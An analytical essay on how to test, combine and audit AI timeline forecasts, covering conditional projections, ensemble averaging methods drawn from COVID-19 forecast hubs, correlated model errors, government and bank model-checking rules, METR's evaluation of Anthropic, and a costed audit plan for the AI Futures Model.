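AI forecasters have only recently begun to state the conditions their forecasts assume. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, though some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. Readers therefore cannot tell whether dates published before August, such as Kokotajlo's mid-2028,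 allowed for them.

Events can still count against these dates, because a slowdown can only delay a milestone. If the Automated Coder arrives well before the modellers' range, the model's projected progress was too slow, whatever governments did. A late arrival is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model was wrong or that a government acted, perhaps in response to the forecast.

A projection of what would happen if AI development slowed also needs to define a slowdown. A company might delay a training run for safety tests, a town might refuse a data centre, or a government might restrict chip exports. Unless the modellers say in advance which of these count, they or their critics can decide after seeing the outcome.

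The August version of the model now simulates the training runs in which developers use new algorithms. The modellers say this also lets them predict what would happen if a policy reduced the compute available for AI development. That is a claim about the difference between two futures, like the Inquiry's claim about two lockdown dates.

### A pair of scenarios to check later

The group also published a simple model that is small enough to work through by hand. It tracks coding uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The wait is then

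5 · log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

To turn this into a test of a compute limit, suppose that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, with larger training runs and better algorithms each contributing a factor of about 3.2. Suppose also that uplift depends only on effective compute. A limit that freezes the size of the largest training run but lets algorithms keep improving then halves the growth in orders of magnitude and lengthens the doubling time of uplift to 10 months. A modeller starting from an uplift of 2 on 1 January 2027 could register these two scenarios, whose growth rates are invented.

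| | No limit | Limit on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, January 2028 | 3.2 times that of January 2027 | Same as in January 2027 |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency over the year | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Coding uplift, January 2028 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Automated Coder | October 2028 | July 2030 |

The projected effect of the limit is a delay of 21 months. The one-year figures matter because somebody can check them long before either date. A real registration would also need ranges, so a scorer could calculate a weighted interval score for whichever scenario occurred.

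The modeller should also state which trial or survey will supply the uplift figure, on what tasks and with which staff, because the choice of measurement moves the projected date by about as much as the policy does. METR's trial with open-source developers suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time, the Automated Coder is 33 months away starting from 1.2 and 13 months away starting from 4.

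Evaluators also need a source of data on training compute. An auditor or regulator with access to the companies could record it each quarter, along with algorithmic efficiency. Without those records, an evaluator in 2028 would have the same difficulty that Howerton's team had with compliance.

Actual conditions will probably fall between the scenarios. Suppose the largest training run doubles in 2027, algorithms improve as assumed, and the measured uplift in January 2028 is 4. The no-limit scenario is closer to what happened, but its projection of 6.3 is 2.3 too high. Putting the actual compute growth into the equation gives 4.8, so 1.5 of the error came from the scenario's assumption about compute growth and 0.8 from the model. An evaluator can separate the two only if the modeller has archived a working copy of the program with its original settings.

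The most doubtful entry in the table is the algorithmic gain under the limit. Researchers need compute to test ideas, so a limit could also slow algorithmic progress. If efficiency gained half as many orders of magnitude per year, uplift would reach only 2.5 after a year and the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2034. This change would lengthen the projected delay from under two years to more than five.

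If no government limits compute, nobody will ever observe the outcomes projected under a limit. Comparing companies with different amounts of compute would help a little, but they also differ in staff, data and skill. An AI company could learn more by giving similar research teams different compute budgets for several months and measuring how much each improved its algorithms. The projected delay from a limit depends mostly on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute, and this experiment would test that assumption without requiring a law.

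## Combining several models into one forecast

Few of the checks so far can show which AI forecasting model is best. Live scores cover about two years, and the conditions a projection assumes may never occur. An adviser can combine several models into an ensemble, as the COVID-19 hubs did every week. Whether this improves an AI forecast depends on how the adviser averages the models and on whether the models make different mistakes.

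### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

A model of a future milestone usually produces a curve F(x), the probability that the milestone arrives by date x. Analysts have two main ways to average such curves. In a linear pool, they pick a date and average the probabilities that the models give for it:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …

The weights w add up to 1. In quantile averaging, analysts pick a probability θ and average the dates at which the models reach it:

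F⁻¹(θ) = w₁F₁⁻¹(θ) + w₂F₂⁻¹(θ) + …

Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to two models whose forecasts are normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Model A's forecast is centred on the start of 2028 with a standard deviation of 1 year, and model B's is centred on the start of 2036 with a standard deviation of 3 years.

| | Model A | Model B | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean date | 2028 | 2036 | 2032 | 2032 |
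| Standard deviation | 1 year | 3 years | 4.6 years | 2 years |
| Probability by the start of 2030 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| Probability from 2030 to the start of 2033 | 2% | 14% | 8% | 53% |

The last column is easy to calculate because averaging the quantiles of normal curves gives another normal curve, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains. Its centre and standard deviation are the averages of the originals. The pool has two humps, and its variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their centres. That is 5 + 16 = 21, so its standard deviation is about 4.6. Roughly three-quarters of the pool's variance comes from disagreement between the models' centres, which quantile averaging removes.

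The right method depends on why the models disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the pool suits models that describe different possible worlds, and that quantile averaging suits models that give noisy estimates of the same thing. They tested both methods on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. In one test, two models assumed that immunity wears off and two assumed that it lasts. An epidemic could die out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases in a year, or persist, with 1,500 to 2,000. Quantile averaging gave a forecast that peaked between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, but few simulated epidemics ended in that range. The pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

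Waning immunity hardly affected the number of cases in the worst week, and the models' forecasts of that number differed mainly because they assumed different rates of spread. For these forecasts, quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates.

The dispute over exponential and superexponential time horizons resembles the dispute over immunity. If one of the two curves is roughly right, the milestone is unlikely to fall halfway between the dates they predict. In the example above, quantile averaging puts more than half of the probability in a three-year period that is unlikely under both models. The pool is therefore better for forecasting the date of a distant milestone. Quantile averaging makes more sense for forecasting next quarter's time horizon, because most forecasters extend the same recent trend and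 differ only in how they measure it.

Pooling well-calibrated models that disagree gives ranges that are too wide. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that this usually happens in short-term epidemic forecasts. But for COVID-19 projections over several months, individual models were overconfident, and a trimmed pool, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value and averages the rest, did best. AI timeline models are probably more like the long-range projections, since the AI Futures Project moved its median by three to five years in a single revision.

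### What the COVID-19 ensembles achieved

Between May and December 2020, the US Hub's ensemble of death forecasts averaged 37% less error than the baseline, the lowest error of any model. It was also the only model that ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, although several others ranked first more often.

The European hub's record is similar. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared the hub's ensemble with 29 models over a year. Across 32 countries and four forecast distances, the ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' results for cases and 91% for deaths. But it beat every individual model in only 3 countries for cases and 8 for deaths. An ensemble mainly protects officials from choosing a bad model, since they can't know in advance which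 model will be best in their country.

Both hubs first took the mean of the teams' quantiles and later switched to the median, because one extreme forecast can distort a mean. If five teams forecast 90, 95, 100, 110 and 10,000 deaths, the mean is 2,079 and the median is 100. Actual forecasts for Ohio differed by orders of magnitude in the week of 15 February 2021, just after the state had added thousands of previously unreported deaths to its total. Sherratt and colleagues found that for European deaths one week ahead, an unweighted mean had 81% more error than the baseline, while an unweighted median of the same forecasts had 39% less.

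The next refinement is to give better models more weight. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this at the US Hub. They took the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave model m a weight proportional to

exp(−θ · s_m)

where s_m is the model's error relative to the baseline and θ is a number that they re-estimated every week. If θ is 0, all ten models count equally. If it is 2, a model with a relative error of 0.7 gets about twice the weight of one with 1.1, and if it is 10, about 55 times the weight.

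For US deaths, this trained ensemble beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week, and the Hub adopted it in November 2021. For US cases, it did worse once the team tested it on new forecasts, and in Europe it did worse for both cases and deaths. The results differed because a few models had consistently good records on deaths, but the best case models kept changing. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in the Hub that forecast rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. The trained ensemble gave it more weight just as its accuracy collapsed. Karlen-pypm kept forecasting growth as the wave receded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score.

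Ray and colleagues found in hindsight that limiting any one model's weight to 20% or 30% made the case forecasts much better. The Hub used a 30% limit from January 2022.

Combining forecasts of AI progress would raise the same problem. Forecasters who expected fast progress have had the best scores in 2025 and 2026, so a trained ensemble would now give them the most weight. That would make it the method most vulnerable to a slowdown.

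Ensembles don't need many models. The November 2026 study *The influence of ensemble size and composition* recombined the European hub's models into ensembles of every possible size for five countries, and most of the improvement came by the third or fourth model. Choosing models by their recent scores didn't consistently help. Mixing different types of model didn't clearly help either, but none of the available models were near-copies of each other, so the study couldn't show how much near-copies would hurt. It recommends an unweighted median of about four to six models.

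In 2022, Sam Abbott and colleagues tried to replace the European ensemble with one simple model that imitated how its case forecasts behaved. They ran the model in real time for six months. It often behaved like the ensemble, and its ranges were better calibrated, but it scored worse around the peaks of waves. A single well-designed model may therefore match some of a hub's performance, although Abbott's team could only design theirs after watching the hub's ensemble.

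### Why the errors must differ

Averaging reduces error when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Suppose 100 people die, and two models forecast 90 and 120. Their average misses by 5, while a model picked at random misses by 15 on average. If the models forecast 110 and 120 instead, their average misses by 15, the same as a random pick. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, calls the first case bracketing.

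With many models, the benefit depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If each of N models has an error variance of σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then, as *Hear Both Sides* (2026) derives,

variance of the average = (σ²/N) · (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

Suppose each model's forecast date has a typical error of 4 years. If the errors are independent, averaging ten models reduces the typical error to 1.3 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces it to 3.2 years, ten to 3.0, and an unlimited number to 2.8. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that a group of experts can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so at a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two.

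Models with correlated errors also produce similar forecasts, which makes the combined forecast look more accurate than it is. If the correlation is 0.8, ten models with a typical error of 4 years scatter around their average by only about 1.8 years, but the average is typically off by 3.6. A reader who uses the scatter to measure the uncertainty of the combined forecast underestimates that uncertainty by about half.

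Climate scientists have long dealt with this problem because modelling groups share methods and code. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) concludes that the spread of a major set of climate models probably understates the uncertainty for this reason. Related models can also shift the central estimate. In *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021), the probability of more than 2°C of warming under a moderate emissions scenario was 72% with 13 selected models and 85% with all 24 available models, several of which were closely related.

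Most AI timeline models use METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's data on computing power or Jones's growth law, and Kwa's borrows parameter values from the others. An analyst who weights every published version equally gives the most weight to whichever group publishes most. Suppose three versions of one model give 2028, and two unrelated models give 2033 and 2036. The median of the five is 2028. If the analyst first merges the three versions into one, the median is 2033. Ray and colleagues suggested grouping similar COVID-19 models in this way but did not test it.

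### Three routes to the Automated Coder

In January 2023, Epoch AI staff made an early attempt to weigh AI timeline models against one another by reviewing the published forecasts and rating how convincing they found each one. Among detailed models of AI development, they rated Cotra's the highest, with a median of around 2050. Among models based on how often ambitious research goals succeed, they preferred one by Davidson, with a median after 2100. The ratings were judgments because nobody had scores to base them on. If today's forecasts are roughly right, both medians were too late, and any weighted combination of the two would also have been too late.

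The AI Futures Project now combines several methods in a single model. Until August 2026, the model used only time horizons to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, so its dates depended on disputed assumptions about the right threshold and superexponential growth. The August version added two other methods, which the project calls anchors.

The first new anchor is coding uplift, which the model extends from its present level and growth rate. The second is the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors extend that relationship to guess a company's revenue when it reaches the Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

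Each author gave the three anchors personal weights, and the model combines the results in a weighted mixture, or linear pool. The authors give uplift the most weight because they find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue would go with it. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift but less closely linked to the milestone.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him almost the same date. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would produce, so he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. He also noted that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the world kept moving at 75% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%, which he saw as further agreement. He made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's and a month earlier.

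The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because one person chose the parameters for all three anchors. Someone who already expects the milestone in about two years can choose a matching revenue figure without calculating anything. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They said they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but that Lifland had seen the output of a simple uplift model before setting his uplift values.

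Fast growth also makes it easier for forecasts to agree even when their thresholds are wrong. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a revenue threshold that is five times too high delays the forecast date by about 11 months. The same error delays the date by about 12 months for uplift, whose gain doubles every five months, and by about 9 months for time horizons, which double every four. Kokotajlo could therefore have been wrong by a factor of five about any of the thresholds and still have gotten dates within a year of one another.

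Finally, all three anchors feed into one model. Each sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the same equations then determine how quickly developers reach that level. An error in those equations therefore moves all three dates together. Such an error may explain why the model did not predict the speed-up at Anthropic that the authors inferred in November, and agreement between the anchors could not have revealed the error.

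If the errors of the three anchors have a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, they are equivalent to about 1.15 independent methods under the variance formula. Their dates would also be close together whether or not they were right. The agreement does show that Kokotajlo's beliefs about time horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another. Large differences between the dates would have exposed a mistake, so his small increase in confidence was justified.

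His co-author Brendan Halstead adjusted his forecast in the other direction. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This adjustment is easier to defend, because an error common to all three anchors would not show up as disagreement between them.

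Forecasters could test the convergence properly by having a different person choose the parameters for each anchor without seeing the others' choices or any dates. They could also run the anchors through a second model with different equations, such as Kwa's.

### What an AI forecast hub would need

An AI forecast hub would collect forecasts from separate teams, whose errors could be less alike than those of three methods inside one model. It could follow most of the COVID-19 hubs' procedure but would have to make several choices differently.

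| Element | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Scored targets | Longest time horizon on a named METR task set, top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, revenue of listed AI companies, number of models above 10^25 FLOP |
| Unscored targets | Dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder, with one definition for all teams |
| Forecast distances | 3, 6, 9 and 12 months for scored targets |
| Format | Quantiles for quantities, probabilities by fixed dates for milestones |
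| Baseline | Recent exponential trend, with ranges based on its past errors |
| Combination | Median for quantities, linear pool for milestones |
| Weights | Equal for each family of related models |

Agreeing on which event to forecast would take the most work. Kwa forecasts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development, the AI Futures Project forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, and Davidson forecasts when AI will automate all cognitive tasks. These are different events, so an average of the dates would not be a forecast of any of them. The hub would also have to separate forecasts from projections, which depend on stated assumptions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that no government slows AI development, so averaging them with forecasts that allow for regulation would give a date with no clear assumption about regulation.

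Milestone forecasts need a different format because a milestone may never happen. A forecaster who gives a 15% chance that AI will never reach a milestone has no date for the 90% quantile, so that quantile can't be averaged. Teams can avoid this by giving the probability of arrival by fixed dates, such as the end of 2027, 2030, 2035 and 2050. The hub can then average those probabilities, which is called a linear pool. A pool also gives weight to unusual forecasts. If one model in ten gives a high probability of takeoff within a year, it adds up to 10 percentage points to the pooled probability but would barely change the median.

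The hub should wait a long time before training its weights. A COVID-19 model that covered all fifty states had about 2,100 scored forecasts in the 12 weeks that Ray and colleagues used to set its weight. An AI team that made 16 forecasts a year would need about 130 years to make that many, though the COVID-19 forecasts overlapped heavily and so held less information than 2,100 independent ones would.

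Organisers would also have to decide whether to admit forecasts made by AI systems, which could fill the hub cheaply. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) tested sixteen language models on fifteen short cases with no single correct answer. Their responses were as varied as those of about 1.7 independent voices, compared with 1.4 for repeated runs of a single model. Forecasting questions might produce more variety, but until someone shows that, a hub could treat all its AI forecasters as one family.

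Shandross and colleagues describe free tools that store forecasts in a standard table and calculate both kinds of ensemble. In 2024 and 2025, more than a dozen public health hubs used the wider system these tools belong to.

### The case against a hub

A combined forecast can hide the disagreement that policymakers most need to see. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and talk regularly, yet when a reader pointed out in August that their dates had not moved closer together, Lifland called it somewhat concerning. An official who saw only an average of their forecasts would not learn that they disagree or what they disagree about. Sherratt and colleagues also warned against publishing an ensemble in place of the full range of models.

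A hub might also lack enough independent members. The US Hub at times had more than 40 models, but only a handful of groups build AI timeline models. After grouping the related ones, an organiser might have fewer than the four to six that the European study recommends. The combined forecast would then look like a consensus even though it came from a few people's shared assumptions. Quarterly submissions would also take time that small teams could spend improving their models.

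These objections apply mainly to milestones. Forecasts of next year's time horizons, revenue and model counts can be proven wrong within months, and a dated archive of them would be useful even if the hub never combined them. For milestones, the hub could publish the teams' curves side by side, each with its conditions, and show a pooled forecast only alongside them. If most teams revised their dates after the same METR measurement, readers could see how much the models depend on one source.

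## Who audits a model, by what rules and with what access

The organisers of a forecasting hub can score a forecast, but they cannot make a modeller fix a bug, explain an assumption or hand over data. British civil servants and American bank supervisors have spent more than a decade working out who should do this in their fields, and epidemiologists have a checklist of what forecasters should publish. AI forecasting models have no comparable rules, even when governments read them.

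### Rules for British government models

In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise. Its officials had mixed figures that included inflation with figures that did not when they calculated how much financial security to require from bidders. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed modelling across government and found more than 500 models that departments' business depended on. His review led in 2015 to the Aqua Book, a manual on checking analysis.

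The current edition of *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) sets out four roles for every piece of analysis. The commissioner asks for the work and later accepts it as fit for use. The analyst designs it and carries it out. The assurer reviews it, reports errors and runs further checks. The approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may fill several roles in a quick job, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer.

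A model needs more checking when an error would do more harm or is more likely. New methods, complex models and decisions that rest on a single piece of analysis also need more, up to a review by outsiders. If time is short, the analyst checks the riskiest parts and tells the commissioner what risks remain. Analysts also log how each assumption affects the result, how reliable it is, who made it and who signed it off. Lifland and Kokotajlo published much of this information about their own adjustments, but nobody had to sign them off.

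Each department's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending, is responsible for making sure the checks happen. The department is also accountable for analysis it commissions from outsiders. But no government commissioned the AI Futures Model, so an adviser who finds it online and quotes its dates has no agreed purpose to test it against and no assurer to check it.

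There is little public evidence on compliance. The energy department reports on its checks every year, and a small team at HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, reviews a sample of the authority's most important models. Errors still get through, as in 2023, when the Department for Education's checks missed a mistake that overstated school funding for 2024–25 by about £370 million. Such failures don't lead to fines, but the department reviewed this one internally and published a second review by an outsider.

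### Rules for American banks

Bank supervisors are more specific about what makes a checker effective. In April 2026 three US agencies replaced guidance from 2011, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the older document's central idea of "effective challenge". This means criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Volunteer critics of AI models often have the expertise and independence, but they never have the standing to get changes made.

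A bank that follows the guidance examines a model's design and assumptions, normally before anyone uses it, then compares its output with what happened and keeps monitoring it. If an urgent need makes a review before use impossible, the bank tells users about the model's limits and restricts its use or monitors it more closely. A bank should also validate a model it buys, even if the vendor withholds the code. The agencies also want banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, as many AI timeline models do.

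The rules have become looser. In October 2025 one of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told smaller banks that they did not have to validate every model each year. The 2026 guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, so a bank might not count a trend line with three inputs as a model, although the choice of those inputs can move an AI forecast by years.

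Independent checking can also fail. In January 2012, nine months after the original guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase's internal reviewers approved a new risk model for a trading portfolio. A spreadsheet used in the model divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the portfolio look safer than it was. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio that year, and American and British regulators fined it about $920 million. AI forecasters face no such penalty for a faulty model.

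### A checklist for epidemic forecasts

In 2021 an international group of modellers published EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist for papers that forecast epidemics. Authors should state what they are forecasting and why, and whether they made the forecast in real time or afterwards. They should describe their data and assumptions, share their code or say why they can't, compare the model with a simple benchmark, explain the uncertainty in plain language, and publish the results as date-stamped data. Report 9, published a year earlier without its code, would not have met the checklist.

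Authors fill in the checklist themselves, and only a journal editor can require it. Most AI forecasts appear on blogs and institutes' websites, which have no such editor. The checklist also tests only whether information is reported, not whether it is correct. AI 2027 would have passed despite its interpolation error, because the forecasters had described their method and shared their code. A government office could still, with little effort, refuse to cite any forecast that lacks a completed checklist.

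### Volunteers, bounties and adjustable models

The makers of AI forecasting models are more open than most banks or ministries. The AI Futures Project has published code, graded its own past forecasts and put its model on a website where readers can change the parameters. The site keeps dated copies of the forecasters' settings, so anyone can still open the 16 August 2026 settings behind Kokotajlo's forecast. A reader who doubts his doubling time can replace it and see how the forecast changes. Readers can't replace the equations on the site, so it is less useful for disputes about the model's structure.

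Informal review can be fast. AI 2027's forecasters first answered titotal within weeks. In the same discussion, a reader suggested treating human-driven progress as constant and letting only AI's contribution grow, which is close to the fix the forecasters later made. Anyone could follow and judge the argument. An assurer inside an institution might have found the error before publication, but outsiders would probably never have learned how fragile the forecast was.

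Nobody had to do any of this, though. The critique came after the scenario had found a huge audience, and the forecasters could have ignored it. They had also updated the model without announcing it, for which Lifland apologised, so critics and readers might have been discussing different versions for a while. Under the Aqua Book, someone would have had to control the versions and approve the change.

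The $500 bounties pay only for errors that the authors accept, so a volunteer who reads every line and finds nothing earns nothing. The pay is also low. If titotal spent 100 hours on the critique, the rate was $5 an hour, for work that helped to move one of the medians by more than two years. Bounties may attract people who already want to criticise a famous forecast, but they give people little reason to check an obscure one.

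Small models sometimes get very little checking. When Kwa published a model of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. He also noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusions. His disclosure was more candid than most, and it shows how low the usual standard is. Any reader who understands the algebra could repeat the check in an afternoon.

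### METR inside Anthropic

Volunteers can only check what is public. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic went further than any earlier review, although it examined a company's progress and not a forecasting model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or about 27 person-weeks, which is far more than a volunteer could give. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

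Access to the private version of an Anthropic report let METR learn more than the public could. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both versions were accurate, but the public wording was also consistent with a speedup of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

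METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), but not all of the team agreed. The published evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, or the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

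Most of the rest of METR's evidence is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. These are close to the quantities that takeoff models need most and have the least data for. A public estimate of how quickly research gets harder would have been more useful to modellers than another benchmark score.

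Within five days, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts based on METR's report. Lifland and colleagues warned that their post might contain modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. Their estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused half of it, the estimate falls to 1.4. If the overall acceleration was 1.4-fold and AI caused 80% of it, the estimate falls to 1.3. METR called its 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it. Anyone challenging the new dates therefore has to challenge a judgment whose basis is partly secret.

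Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, because publishing better training methods could speed up the race between companies. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders also have to protect whatever they are given. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole an access key for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. It believed no sensitive information was lost.

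Two months earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because readers could then evaluate the evaluators and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepted that protecting intellectual property would limit this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A milder remedy would be to give a second evaluator the same access as METR and have it estimate the speed-up and AI's share of it before seeing METR's answers. The public would then learn, without seeing the secret evidence, whether two teams reached the same numbers from it.

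### Who benefits from the answer

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

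In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered that METR was neither independent enough nor large enough, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The comparison fails mainly because a bank can't refuse a supervisor's request for records, while Anthropic could refuse METR's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest but still lets Anthropic refuse their requests.

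METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to AI companies. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about risk. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish that. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it depends less on any one company, though it reports that these companies have also given it access and tokens.

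Forecasters have interests as well. The post in which Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward also called for a pause in frontier AI development, and people who want a pause have a reason to prefer alarming dates. But the dates could equally be why they want a pause, since anyone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 has an obvious reason to want one. Developers have incentives in both directions, because fast progress impresses investors, while progress that looks controlled makes regulators easier to reassure. Knowing that someone has a motive therefore doesn't tell a reader which way to correct their forecast.

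The field is also so small that some people hold several jobs at once. Jurkovic, who co-wrote AI 2027's timelines forecast, contributed to the November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues, which supplies data for scoring that forecast. Kwa and Cotra, who make forecasts, also work at METR. There is no sign that this overlap has changed a measurement, and both kinds of work benefit from people who understand the data. But a bank would try to keep a model's builders out of its validation, and an auditor of AI forecasts should at least publish who has worked on what.

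### An audit plan for the AI Futures Model

Suppose a regulator has to decide by the end of June 2027 whether to hire and train 60 AI evaluators immediately or wait two years. Hiring early costs an extra £12 million. Being unprepared if the Automated Coder arrives before the end of 2028 would cost £60 million. If p is the probability that it does, hiring early is worthwhile when

p × £60 million > £12 million

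so when p is above 20%. These figures are invented, but every real decision has some such threshold, and it determines what the audit must establish. Whether the median is in March or October matters little here. What matters is whether p could really be below 20%.

The project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If the regulator sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push the milestone past 2028, the model's probability has to be above 20%/0.75, or about 27%, to meet the regulator's 20% threshold. The forecasters' figure is well above that, since they expect the harder milestone of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The auditors have to look for errors large enough to bring it below 27%.

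The expected saving from an audit limits how much to spend on it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that an audit would show that p is 5%. If it did, the expected cost of waiting would be £3 million and the audit would save £9 million, so its expected value is a fifth of that, or £1.8 million. Three people working for ten weeks at £3,000 a week each would cost £90,000, so a thorough audit is well worth the money.

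The regulator should hire auditors who do not work for the AI Futures Project, METR or an AI developer, and name an official with the power to stop staff using the forecast. It should also pay the forecasters for their time, under a contract that obliges them to answer written questions within 30 days. The auditors would ask for

- the code, input files, random seed and settings of the published run, and a list of every change since August 2026;
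- a log of the parameters, with the source, range and author of each, and its effect on p;
- the model's own result beside each forecaster's adjusted one;
- a written explanation of why the August version gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the forecasters inferred in November;
- a statement of paid work, job offers and shared staff between the forecasters, METR and the developers.

They would then run six tests.

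| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Rerun the published settings | p within 2 percentage points of the published figure |
| Have a second programmer rebuild the model from its written description | Median within 3 months, or an explanation of the gap |
| Run the model backwards | AI never slows research down, and speeds it up by at most 10% before 2025 |
| Score the archived August 2026 forecasts of time horizons and revenue | Error no larger than that of the recent trend, on a logarithmic scale |
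| Vary each input and replace the superexponential curve with an exponential one | p stays above 27% |
| Use a 1.3-fold acceleration, half of it due to AI, in place of METR's central figures | p stays above 27% |

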